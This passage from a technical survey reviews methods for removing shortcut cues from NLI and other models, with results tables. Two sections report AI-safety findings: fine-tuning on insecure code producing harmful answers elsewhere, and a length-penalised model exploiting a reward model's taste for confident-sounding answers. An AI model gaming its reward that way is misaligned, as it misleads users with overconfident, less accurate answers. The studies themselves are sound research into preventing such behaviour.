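To test what remained in the hypothesis vectors, Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier predicted the label almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Adversarial training had therefore made the cue hard for one classifier to use without removing it. Part of the problem may be the encoder's pretrained word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. Even with random encoder weights, a classifier reached 63% accuracy, compared with 34% for always guessing the most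 common label. A classifier could recover less of the cue from the version with random premises, but that version was also much worse at NLI.

Results on other datasets were somewhat better. After training on SNLI, the version with a second classifier beat ordinary training on 9 of 12 other test sets, but scored 1.1 points lower on SNLI on average. The gain was less than 2 points on eight of the nine and 6.5 points on the other, a dataset built from semantic-role annotations, whose cues are very different from SNLI's. On MultiNLI, which has similar cues to SNLI, the gain was about 1.5 points. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the removal separately for each test set, using labelled examples from the same dataset.

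*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) used up to 20 adversarial classifiers at once. With 2,048-dimensional hypothesis vectors, as in InferSent, a new linear classifier recovered the label 66% of the time after ordinary training, 62% after training against one classifier and 53% after training against 20. Shorter vectors were easier to remove the bias from, and with 256 dimensions, training against five classifiers lowered the figure to 42%.

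But this applies only to linear classifiers. After training against ten linear adversaries, a new linear classifier got 56%, while a small neural network got 66%. The cue was still in the vectors, but in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use.

Training against 20 classifiers raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points across 13 test sets, including SNLI, compared with 1.6 points for training against one. Two of the datasets account for about four fifths of the 2.5-point gain. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on SNLI and by 1.7 points on its hard items.

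### Switching off weights

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, looked for the weights responsible for a shortcut. They started from a BERT model that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning and froze its weights. They then gave each weight W_ij a trainable score S_ij and had the model use

W′_ij = W_ij if S_ij is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Training changed only the scores, using a loss that counts examples less when a weak bias-only model does well on them. The result is a mask, a list of the weights to switch off. The mask takes up little space, and removing it restores the original model, so one BERT can have several masks for different purposes. But finding a mask was slow, taking 12 passes through the data.

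The mask lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.4% to 81.9% and raised accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to 68.7%. Retraining all of BERT's weights with the same loss and bias-only model gave slightly worse results on both (81.0% and 67.1%). A mask trained with the ordinary loss already reached 64.2% on HANS, so about a third of the gain there did not depend on the bias-only model.

The mask made the model rely more on another shortcut. On MultiNLI entailments with a negation word in the hypothesis, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.6%. When Meissner and colleagues instead used a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, accuracy on these examples rose to 79.0%, but accuracy on HANS was only 64.3%, about what masking achieves with the ordinary loss. With a weak bias-only model, researchers don't have to identify the cue, but they also don't know which cue the mask will affect.

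*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to larger models. The method switches off neurons in a single layer and needs at most ten examples to find them.

### Hiding the words a model relies on

Divergence-based regularisation changes what the model learns from its most influential words. In *DBR* (2025), Li, Tang and colleagues first fine-tune an ordinary BERT and estimate how much each word in an example contributes to the probability of the correct label. They treat the top three as possible shortcut words. A second BERT then sees each example twice, once as it is and once with these words hidden. Its loss is

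L = L_label + λ · JSD(p, q),

where L_label is the usual loss, and p and q are the model's predictions with and without the three words. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With m as the average of p and q, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ_j p_j log(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ_j q_j log(q_j / m_j).

Suppose the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 when given the whole example and 0.4 when the three words are hidden, and splits the rest evenly between the other two labels. The divergence is then 0.15. With λ at 1.5, the value used for MultiNLI, this adds 0.22 to an ordinary loss of 0.11. The model can reduce the penalty by relying more on the other words.

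Hiding words is harmful if they are the ones that matter. In a film review, the most influential word may well be *excellent*, and a model shouldn't learn to ignore it. Li and colleagues therefore hide the words only some of the time. A small bias-only model predicts the label from the three words alone, and the more confident it is, the more often they hide the words. Always hiding them gave 83.9% on MultiNLI and 67.4% on HANS. The selective version did better, and the table shows its results.

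| Test | Ordinary BERT | Divergence-based regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (mismatched) | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MultiNLI, hard items | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 68.6% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| FEVER, with claim cues balanced | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| Quora duplicate questions | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| PAWS | 33.5% | 41.8% |

The gain on HANS is about as large as with the mask, but accuracy on MultiNLI does not fall. The mask lowered accuracy on the Quora questions by 2.5 points and did not raise it on PAWS. However, the second BERT trained for 12 passes through the data, and extra passes alone tend to raise accuracy on HANS.

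It's also doubtful that the method specifically finds shortcut words. The small bias-only model labelled over 97% of MultiNLI examples correctly from three words each. No set of surface cues in MultiNLI predicts labels that well, and BERT scores only 84.5% on new examples. The small model receives the three words as BERT encodings, which probably contain information about the rest of the sentence pair, and it was tested on examples from the training set. Its confidence may therefore be a poor measure of how much an example depends on a cue.

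### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

With larger models, researchers often describe a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern v across the numbers in an activation h. If v has length 1, the product v · h measures how strongly the pattern is present, and

h′ = h − (v · h) v

is the same activation without it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this step throughout fine-tuning. The model has to learn the task without the chosen directions, so it can't learn to rely on them. Someone first has to find candidate directions and decide which ones represent an unwanted concept.

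*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* describes a method called GRASP that doesn't require this choice. It starts with an ordinary fine-tune using LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small update ΔW for each weight matrix. Any such update is a sum of components,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each component responds to one direction v in a layer's input and adds to one direction u in its output, with strength σ. GRASP assumes that the largest component, u₁v₁ᵀ, is the cue. It then discards the update and fine-tunes the original model again, this time removing that component from the gradient G at every step:

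G′ = G − (u₁ᵀ G v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ.

Unlike ablation, this doesn't delete anything the model already had in that direction. It only keeps fine-tuning from adding to it.

The cue should be in the largest component if it pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task consists of many different skills that push them in different ways. The paper proves that the overlap between the largest component and the true cue direction (1 if they are identical) is at least

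1 − 2m / (a√r),

apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here a is the average size of the cue's push, m is the size of the task's average push, and r is the number of skills among which the task's push is spread. If the cue pushes twice as hard as the task and there are 25 skills, the overlap is at least 0.8. If they push equally hard and there are only four skills, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

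The main experiment used a coding model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws. The task here is to write such code, and the unwanted effect is that the model also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were harmful and the share of insecure code on new coding prompts, which was 40% before fine-tuning. The two rows for concept ablation differ in whether principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was used to find the candidate directions.

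| Fine-tuning | Labels needed to find the direction | Harmful answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, PCA | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, SAE | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction | Yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The fourth row changes the gradient in the same way as GRASP, but takes its direction from answers that a judge labelled as harmful or harmless. With this method, 0.6% of answers were harmful after one pass through the data, but the problem had largely returned after two. With GRASP, the model gave no harmful answers after either two or three passes.

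A second experiment fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced harmful answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the medical data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning (2.28 on a scale from 0 to 5). Removing GRASP's directions from the activations of the finished model reduced harmful answers further, to 0.3%, but lowered the style score to 1.18.

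In a third experiment, the same small model was fine-tuned on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers to political questions 34% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 47%, and GRASP raised it to 40%. Both methods also lowered the quality of the model's financial advice, from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

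GRASP needs no advance knowledge of the cue, but the largest component isn't always a cue. The paper suggests inspecting the component and judging whether to remove it, which takes knowledge of the task. The paper's datasets also suited the method because the unwanted quality ran through all or most of the examples. In MultiNLI, by contrast, fewer than 1% of the training pairs have full overlap, so the overlap cue may never dominate the update. The paper did not test GRASP on NLI.

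### Compressing the update after training

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They fine-tune all of a model's weights in the ordinary way, subtract the original weights to get ΔW, and split it into components as above. They keep only the largest components and add them back to the original weights. The method takes the original and fine-tuned weights as input and requires no further training.

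The experiments covered three models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B) and four datasets: MultiNLI, FEVER, the Quora questions and CivilComments, where online comments mentioning certain groups of people are often labelled "toxic". In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, compression narrowed the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the cue and examples that don't. The reduction ranged from 23% (Gemma on MultiNLI) to 68% (Qwen2.5-0.5B on CivilComments). A 68% reduction is about threefold, whereas the abstract gives up to fivefold. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points each time.

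Keeping 5–20% of the components gave the best results. Sun and Troitskii chose the best share for each combination by measuring the gap itself on test data balanced between the groups. This requires knowing the cue, so the method works without labels only once the share is fixed.

The order of the components seems to matter. Keeping the smallest ones instead made accuracy collapse before the gap had narrowed much, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. Training with LoRA, which limits the number of components from the start, didn't narrow the gap without losing accuracy.

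A simpler explanation for at least part of the effect is that discarding most of the update brings the model closer to the original, which had never learned the dataset's cues. In an extreme case, Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned a model on film reviews in which every negative review began with a marker. The model relied on the marker and scored 51% on balanced data. Compression raised this to 87%, but only by undoing the fine-tuning, since the original model already scored 88%. They acknowledge that on the ordinary datasets they can't say how much of the gain comes from removing the shortcut and how much from moving back towards the original model.

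GRASP deletes the largest component of the update, while Sun and Troitskii keep only that component. Each choice could suit the data it was tested on. A harmful persona that appears in every training example may well produce the largest component, and a cue that helps with only some examples may end up among the smaller ones. But neither study tested its method on the other's datasets, and the two fine-tuned in different ways. Nobody can yet tell in advance which components to remove for a new dataset, and a wrong choice could keep the shortcut and delete part of what the model learned about the task.

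### When the cue and the task overlap

All these methods work best if one part of the model encodes only the cue. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that adversarial training and null-space projection can go wrong even then. Null-space projection repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the cue and removes the direction that the classifier uses.

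Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, t for the task and c for the cue, and four examples have the values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The cue is present when c is positive, so a classifier could detect it perfectly from c alone. But a classifier trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples gives t and c equal weight, because that distance is 1.41 when it uses t + c and only 1 when it uses c alone.

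Removing the direction of this sum leaves only the difference t − c. The first two examples both become (0, 0), so the difference in their task values is lost. The other two become (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which still show whether the cue is present.

In the paper's experiments, which included MultiNLI and Twitter data, null-space projection removed more of the task's features as the cue's correlation with the label increased, until the model did no better than chance. When the method was applied to a classifier that didn't use the cue, the resulting classifier either used it or was less accurate. Adversarial training usually left about as much of the cue in the representation as ordinary training did. The proofs assume that the task and the cue occupy separate dimensions of the representation, which should make removal easier than it is in a real network.

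Newer methods limit the damage by changing fewer parts of the model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, studied reasoning models that solve a maths problem but fail when someone adds an irrelevant condition to it. From up to 20 such pairs per model, they computed two directions in which the activations differ. One comes from the points in the answer where the added condition changes the model's predictions most, and the other from the average over whole answers. They removed these directions from the output weights of the neurons and attention heads that contribute to them,

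W′ = W − d(dᵀW),

where d is the direction, with length 1. The edit requires no training, but one has to know what kind of distraction to guard against.

After the edits, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on the altered problems and 2 points on the originals, across five models and five sets of problems. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, editing only the attention heads raised accuracy from 46.1% to 55.6% on the altered problems and from 60.0% to 65.6% on the originals. Editing the neurons as well raised accuracy on the altered problems further, to 61.5%, but lowered it on the originals to 63.3%.

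## When a restricted model turns to another shortcut

Training a model against one cue leaves every other cue in the data. If a second cue also predicts the label, the model can lower its loss by relying on it without learning the intended feature. On MultiNLI, BERT with Meissner and colleagues' mask relied less on word overlap but made more mistakes on entailments with a negation word, a possible sign of this shift. To study the problem under controlled conditions, Ravichander and colleagues built six tasks and planted two cues in each. They trained BERT against one cue (the "known" cue) and did nothing about the other (the "hidden" cue), which represents a cue developers haven't noticed.

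### Six tasks with two cues

The first three tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences, and the other three use pairs of English sentences. Each has two labels.

| Task | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Greater number | Is the first number larger in the first sequence than in the second? |
| Greater sum | Is the sum of the first five numbers larger in the first sequence? |
| Factorisation | Is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13? |
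| Lexical inference | Do the sentences differ by a synonym (*sickness*, *illness*) or by an antonym? |
| Logical inference | Does a list of people walking down the street make a statement with *and* and *or* true? |
| Commonsense inference | In "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders", is *he* the sniper? |

In the number tasks, the known cue is an extra number in one of the sequences, 1 for one label and 2 for the other. The hidden cue is a match between the two sequences, in the last number for one label and the next-to-last for the other. In lexical inference, both sentences normally begin "What the group hate most is". The known cue replaces *hate* with *like* in entailments and with *love* in non-entailments. The hidden cue, a simple version of the word-overlap cue, puts "What we think" or "What we believe" in front of each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences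 in entailments and different phrases in non-entailments.

To measure reliance on a cue, Ravichander and colleagues counted how often the model's prediction was the label that the cue indicated. They averaged over all values of the other cue w₂ and the intended feature t:

p(ŷ | w₁) = Σ_t Σ_w₂ p(ŷ | w₁, w₂, t) · p(w₂) · p(t),

where ŷ is the prediction and w₁ is the cue in question. The cues and the intended feature are independent of each other here, so a model that ignores the cue agrees with it half the time and scores 0.5. A model that always follows it scores 1. Accuracy on test examples without either cue shows separately whether the model has learned the task.

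They compared ordinary training with three debiasing methods: reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation. They averaged the results over five runs. The debiasing methods all used the probabilities of a model that relies on the known cue, or 0.5 where that cue was absent.

### From the known cue to the hidden one

Ordinary BERT followed the known cue between 85% and 99% of the time, depending on the task. Reweighting and the product of experts reduced this to 47–50% on every task, so both succeeded by that measure. The table shows how often the models followed the hidden cue, along with ordinary BERT's accuracy on examples without cues.

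| Task | Accuracy without cues (ordinary) | Hidden cue: ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 94.5% | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Greater sum | 83.0% | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorisation | 49.9% | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Lexical inference | 67.6% | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 100% | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
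| Commonsense inference | 50.2% | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

The factorisation task shows the switch most clearly. Reweighting cut reliance on the known cue from 0.98 to 0.50 but raised reliance on the hidden cue from 0.69 to 0.995. Accuracy without cues stayed at 49.9%, which is chance. BERT couldn't do the task before or after reweighting, but a developer who tested only for the known cue would have considered it a complete success.

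On lexical inference, both reweighting and the product of experts raised reliance on the hidden cue from 0.75 to about 1. Accuracy without cues fell from 67.6% to 67.1% with reweighting but rose to 70.1% with the product of experts. That 2.5-point gain is the largest for any method on any of the six tasks.

BERT switched to the hidden cue most completely on the tasks it was worst at. On the greater-number task, which it had mostly learned, its reliance on the cue rose only to about 0.6. But a model that can do a task may still follow the cue. On logical inference, BERT was almost perfect without cues before and after reweighting, yet after reweighting it followed the hidden cue 90% of the time when it was present. The cue is wrong in half of these cases, and BERT can have got at most 19% of that half right.

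The theory behind the product of experts predicts this switch, because the main model learns from everything except the known cue, including the hidden cue. Data augmentation can fail similarly, since Jha and colleagues' networks could stop relying on the number 2 without learning to detect neighbouring duplicates.

However, some of the rise may not come from new learning. A model might follow the known cue whenever it is present and the hidden cue otherwise. If the known cue is present in two thirds of the test examples and disagrees with the hidden cue in half of those, the model follows the hidden cue 67% of the time. If it then stops using the known cue, it follows the hidden cue 100% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about the hidden cue. These figures are close to the ones for factorisation. The finished model follows the hidden cue almost every time, but Ravichander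 and colleagues report only the overall rate, so we can't tell from their results how much of that reliance was there from the start.

Confidence regularisation shifted the models toward the hidden cue less than the other two methods did. Reliance on that cue rose on three tasks and fell on three, so Ravichander and colleagues' statement that it consistently increases holds only for the other two methods. But accuracy without cues also fell on five tasks and did not improve on the sixth. The largest drop was on the greater-number task, from 94.5% to 85.5%. The models also still relied considerably on the known cue in commonsense inference (0.68). These results fit the method, which lowers a model's confidence without any added incentive to use a second cue.

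Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three English tasks with DeBERTa-large, a larger and stronger relative of BERT, to see whether a newer model would behave differently. They report largely similar behaviour. They give these results only as a chart, and its title and caption are inconsistent about whether it shows the known cue or the hidden one, so the size of the effect in DeBERTa is uncertain.

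### When there is no second cue

Ravichander and colleagues also built versions of the tasks with only the known cue, so the models had no other planted shortcut to switch to. All three methods again brought reliance on the cue close to 0.5, and the highest value was 0.59. The table shows accuracy on examples without the cue.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
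|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 79.6% |
| Greater sum | 85.3% | 83.2% | 69.8% | 79.0% |
| Factorisation | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Lexical inference | 72.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Logical inference | 99.9% | 90.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

On the greater-number task, these methods worked as their advocates expect. The task is easy, the cue was distracting BERT from it, and removing the cue raised accuracy by almost 9 points. Oddly, ordinary training had already reached 94.5% on this task when the data contained both cues, so the gain may partly reflect a low baseline. On the other five tasks, accuracy hardly changed or fell. The product of experts lowered accuracy on the greater-sum task by over 15 points, even though BERT had largely learned that task with ordinary training.

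Ravichander and colleagues conclude that these methods can help when a model takes a shortcut on a task it is able to learn, but can't be expected to help when it is unable to learn the task. That seems right, but whether a model can learn a task depends on the amount of training data. BERT had only 5,000 training pairs for each number task and 2,080 for commonsense inference, compared with 393,000 in MultiNLI, and it might have learned more from a larger set.

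Their measure of difficulty, MDL, doesn't settle this either. The factorisation labels took 16,426 bits to encode, about one bit for each of the 16,417 test pairs, which is no better than guessing. The greater-number labels took only 3,877. But they computed MDL for the English tasks on just 476 examples, and all three tasks came out at roughly one bit per label, including logical inference, which BERT learned almost perfectly from 20,000 examples.

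### How the data change the ranking

No method was best under all conditions. Ravichander and colleagues varied three properties of the lexical inference data, with each cue now matching the label 90% of the time. They also added filtering, which deletes every example that contains the known cue.

Filtering worsened most as the cue became more frequent, because it left fewer training examples. Reweighting and the product of experts usually gave similar results, and with both, models relied less on the known cue as the dataset grew. Filtering didn't need more data for this, because its training examples never contained the known cue.

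Wrong labels made the switch to another shortcut worse. As Ravichander and colleagues corrupted more labels, models with ordinary training or confidence regularisation relied more on the known cue, while those with reweighting, the product of experts or filtering relied more on the hidden one, with filtering showing the strongest effect. Noisy labels make the intended feature less useful, and after filtering the hidden cue is the only shortcut left.

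Confidence regularisation did worse than the other methods under several conditions and was sometimes little better than ordinary training. Utama and colleagues got better results on MultiNLI, where the method matched the product of experts on HANS without losing accuracy. But HANS tests for only one family of cues, and MultiNLI has far more examples that its bias-only model can't solve.

It's hard to say how large these effects would be in ordinary data. The tasks are artificial and have at most two cues, which are unrelated to each other and irrelevant to the task. Real cues such as *not* often help determine the label, and a real dataset may contain dozens of weaker cues, so a model might spread its reliance across several instead of switching to one. The bias-only probabilities were also unusually clean because the researchers knew exactly where the cue was. A weak model trained on real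 data would pick up several cues at once, which could leave the restricted model fewer to switch to.

### What stays in the representation

A model that has stopped following a cue may still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with BERT models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. They froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on its representation of a sentence pair. The probe had to say whether the pair contained a particular cue, for instance whether all the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. Half of the pairs did, so guessing costs one bit per pair. The researchers measured how easily the probe could extract the cue by its compression:

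C = (bits needed when guessing) / (MDL with the representation).

For the 18,542 pairs in the MultiNLI overlap set, the probe needs about 5,800 bits at a compression of 3.2 and about 3,900 bits at 4.8. The table shows some of the MultiNLI results next to accuracy on the matching HANS non-entailments.

| BERT model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
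|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation, briefly trained BERT | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Reweighting, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI made each cue easier to extract, and training a model against a cue made that cue easier still. This held for all eight restricted models tested on these two cues. The result goes further than Belinkov and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial training failed to remove a cue from the hypothesis vectors, because here the cue became more accessible than it was without any treatment.

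Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of a single method. Their version of reweighting raises each example's usual weight to the power γ, so an example that the bias-only model solves with 80% confidence has a weight of 0.2 when γ is 1 and 0.0016 when γ is 4. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequence. This is better evidence than a comparison between methods, because methods differ in many other ways.

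Across methods, better results on challenge sets correlated with higher compression in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset. Those six correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, and the seventh, for negation words in MultiNLI, was −0.26. Each rests on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant on its own. On SNLI, two of the restricted models were exceptions, doing better than ordinary BERT on HANS although overlap was harder to extract from them.

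The usual reply is that a probe shows what information a representation contains, not how the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy, reports that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. This is why Ravichander and colleagues measured predictions in their later study. The HANS scores also support the reply, since the models from which overlap was easiest to extract were among those that relied on it least.

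A model may need to represent a cue in order to stop misusing it. BERT has to recognise pairs with high overlap before it can treat them more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that the extra information isn't necessarily harmful and that a representation of negation, for example, may help a model generalise. They also probed the MultiNLI models for nine general sentence properties, such as tense and whether the subject is plural. Training against a cue made these properties only slightly easier to extract, mostly within the variation between runs, while the cue itself became noticeably easier to extract.

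The probing results show that good predictions on a challenge set are poor evidence that the cue has gone from the model. They don't show whether the model still uses that cue or has switched to another shortcut. A model that still encodes the cue could presumably pick it up again quickly if it were later fine-tuned on data where the cue worked, though Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this.

### Other evidence of switching

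In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to recognise types of car from pictures in which the background and a nearby object were both cues. Methods that used labels for only one cue made the models rely more on the other. One such method reduced the loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 15 to 4 points but increased the loss on unusual objects from 11 to 27. With labels for both cues, the same method reduced both losses.

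In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about language models and propose a way to reduce several shortcuts at once. They warn that removing a weak cue may lead a model to rely on a stronger one, but their direct evidence for this also comes from images.

The closest recent test on a large language model comes from reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores another model's answers and training pushes that model towards higher scores. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so developers often subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters on the reward

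score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. A token is a word or part of a word. The table compares the two extremes.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
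| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty worked as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had changed neither, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, as did the model's tendency to change its answer to agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models also favour answers that sound confident, and that the model exploited this preference once longer answers stopped earning higher rewards.

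That is plausible, but a penalty on length could have produced some of this directly. Expressions of doubt and reasoning steps both add length, so a model trained simply to be brief would drop them even if the reward model didn't favour confidence at all.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a switch to another cue, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on the answers the model gives after training, which may be quite unlike those in the test set. They recommend using the corrected reward to train the model or select answers, then measuring several cues in the resulting answers, not only the corrected one. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a switch. Twelve improved the trained model's answers, but the studies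 didn't check a stated list of other cues.

Such a check can also reveal smaller, less predictable side effects. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used two reward models to choose training examples for Gemma-2-9B. With one, a length penalty shortened Gemma's answers by 22% but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. With the other, the penalty also shortened the answers, but the average number of exclamation marks stayed at 0.24.

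## Accuracy and generalisation on the same tests

Remedies from separate studies are hard to rank because even their untreated models score differently. BERT with ordinary training on MultiNLI scores from 52% to 64% on HANS, depending on who trained it. A remedy that adds eight points in one study can therefore score below the untreated model in another. A few studies avoid this problem by training the same model with each of several remedies and running the same tests on every version.

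### Restriction and augmentation with one model

Tianyu Liu, Xin Zheng and colleagues made the widest such comparison, in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT-base on MultiNLI. To restrict the model, they used Clark and colleagues' reweighting and product of experts against one of three cues: word overlap, words in the hypothesis, or sentence length. To augment the data, they doubled the training set with text swaps, paraphrases or word substitutions. They also combined the predictions of three reweighted models, one for each cue.

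The table shows the median of three runs. The first six rows are challenge sets. The last row averages the scores on four datasets from other sources. This average is not a pure accuracy because one of the four is scored by correlation.

| Test | Ordinary | Product of experts, overlap | Text swap | Paraphrase | Three restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 72.5 |
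| Hard SNLI items | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| Misleading words in the hypothesis | 73.9 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Misleading word pairs across the sentences | 65.4 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 87.7 |
| Premise and hypothesis exchanged | 82.6 | 81.7 | 86.8 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| Other datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 57.7 | 58.1 |

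The product of experts gained 7.2 points on HANS, the test for the cue it targeted, but lost accuracy in six of the seven other rows. The largest loss was on items with misleading words in the hypothesis, which would be expected if BERT had come to rely more on a cue that the training did not target. Paraphrasing gained only 2.7 points on HANS, but its losses elsewhere were tiny.

On average across the five challenge sets other than HANS, the product of experts lost 0.9 points, paraphrasing gained 0.4 and text swap gained 1.1. These averages favour augmentation as the broader remedy, but most of the gain from text swap came from the test with exchanged sentences, whose makers built it by swapping MultiNLI pairs in the same way. Without that test, the gain was 0.3 points. Neither kind of augmentation improved the average on the other datasets.

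The combination of three restricted models did best on HANS and MultiNLI and lost almost nothing elsewhere. It needs three models at prediction time, and some of its advantage could come from pooling their predictions. Liu and colleagues did not report a combination of three ordinary BERT models for comparison. But in their experiments with a larger model, pooling three copies lowered the HANS score from 79.6 to 77.5, so pooling doesn't reliably raise that score.

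Two other ways of handling the three cues at once scored below ordinary training on HANS. Multiplying the three weights of each example gave 54.6, and putting all three bias-only models into one product gave 61.5. Multiplying the weights probably failed because it makes them very small. If each bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, the example's weight is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 instead of 0.3. The length cue also seems to have been a poor target, since reweighting against it alone lowered the HANS score to 56.9.

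### Was it a fair contest?

The study used generic paraphrases and swaps that weren't designed to break the overlap rule, whereas the product of experts had a bias-only model built for that purpose. Min and colleagues' subject-object swaps would have been a better match. Those swaps raised average accuracy on HANS by only about 5 points, less than the product of experts did, but increased the training data by less than a third of a percent.

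Text swap had an unfair advantage in another respect. Large RoBERTa models, trained on four NLI datasets with about 1.35 million examples in total, relabelled about two thirds of the swapped pairs. BERT therefore learned partly from stronger models trained on much more data.

The augmented labels were also noisy. Three people checked 50 examples from each method, and the majority agreed with the label for 84% of the text swaps, 93% of the paraphrases, 82% of the synonym substitutions and 88% of the BERT substitutions. With samples this small, the true rates could be up to about ten points higher or lower. Half of the training set was augmented, so a 16% error rate among the swaps means that about 8% of all labels were wrong, on top of any errors in MultiNLI itself. Cleaner labels might have raised the scores.

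All these differences look small next to the effect of choosing another pretrained model. The table shows scores after ordinary training on MultiNLI.

| Model | HANS | MultiNLI | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 63.8 | 83.5 | 58.0 |
| BERT, large | 70.4 | 85.7 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa, base | 72.0 | 87.4 | 62.0 |
| XLNet, large | 76.7 | 89.3 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa, large | 80.0 | 89.9 | 66.1 |

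Without any remedy, RoBERTa-large beat every treated version of BERT on HANS by at least 7.5 points and also improved on the other datasets. Size alone doesn't explain this, because BERT-large scored slightly below BERT-base with a product of experts, and RoBERTa-base nearly matched the combination of three restricted models.

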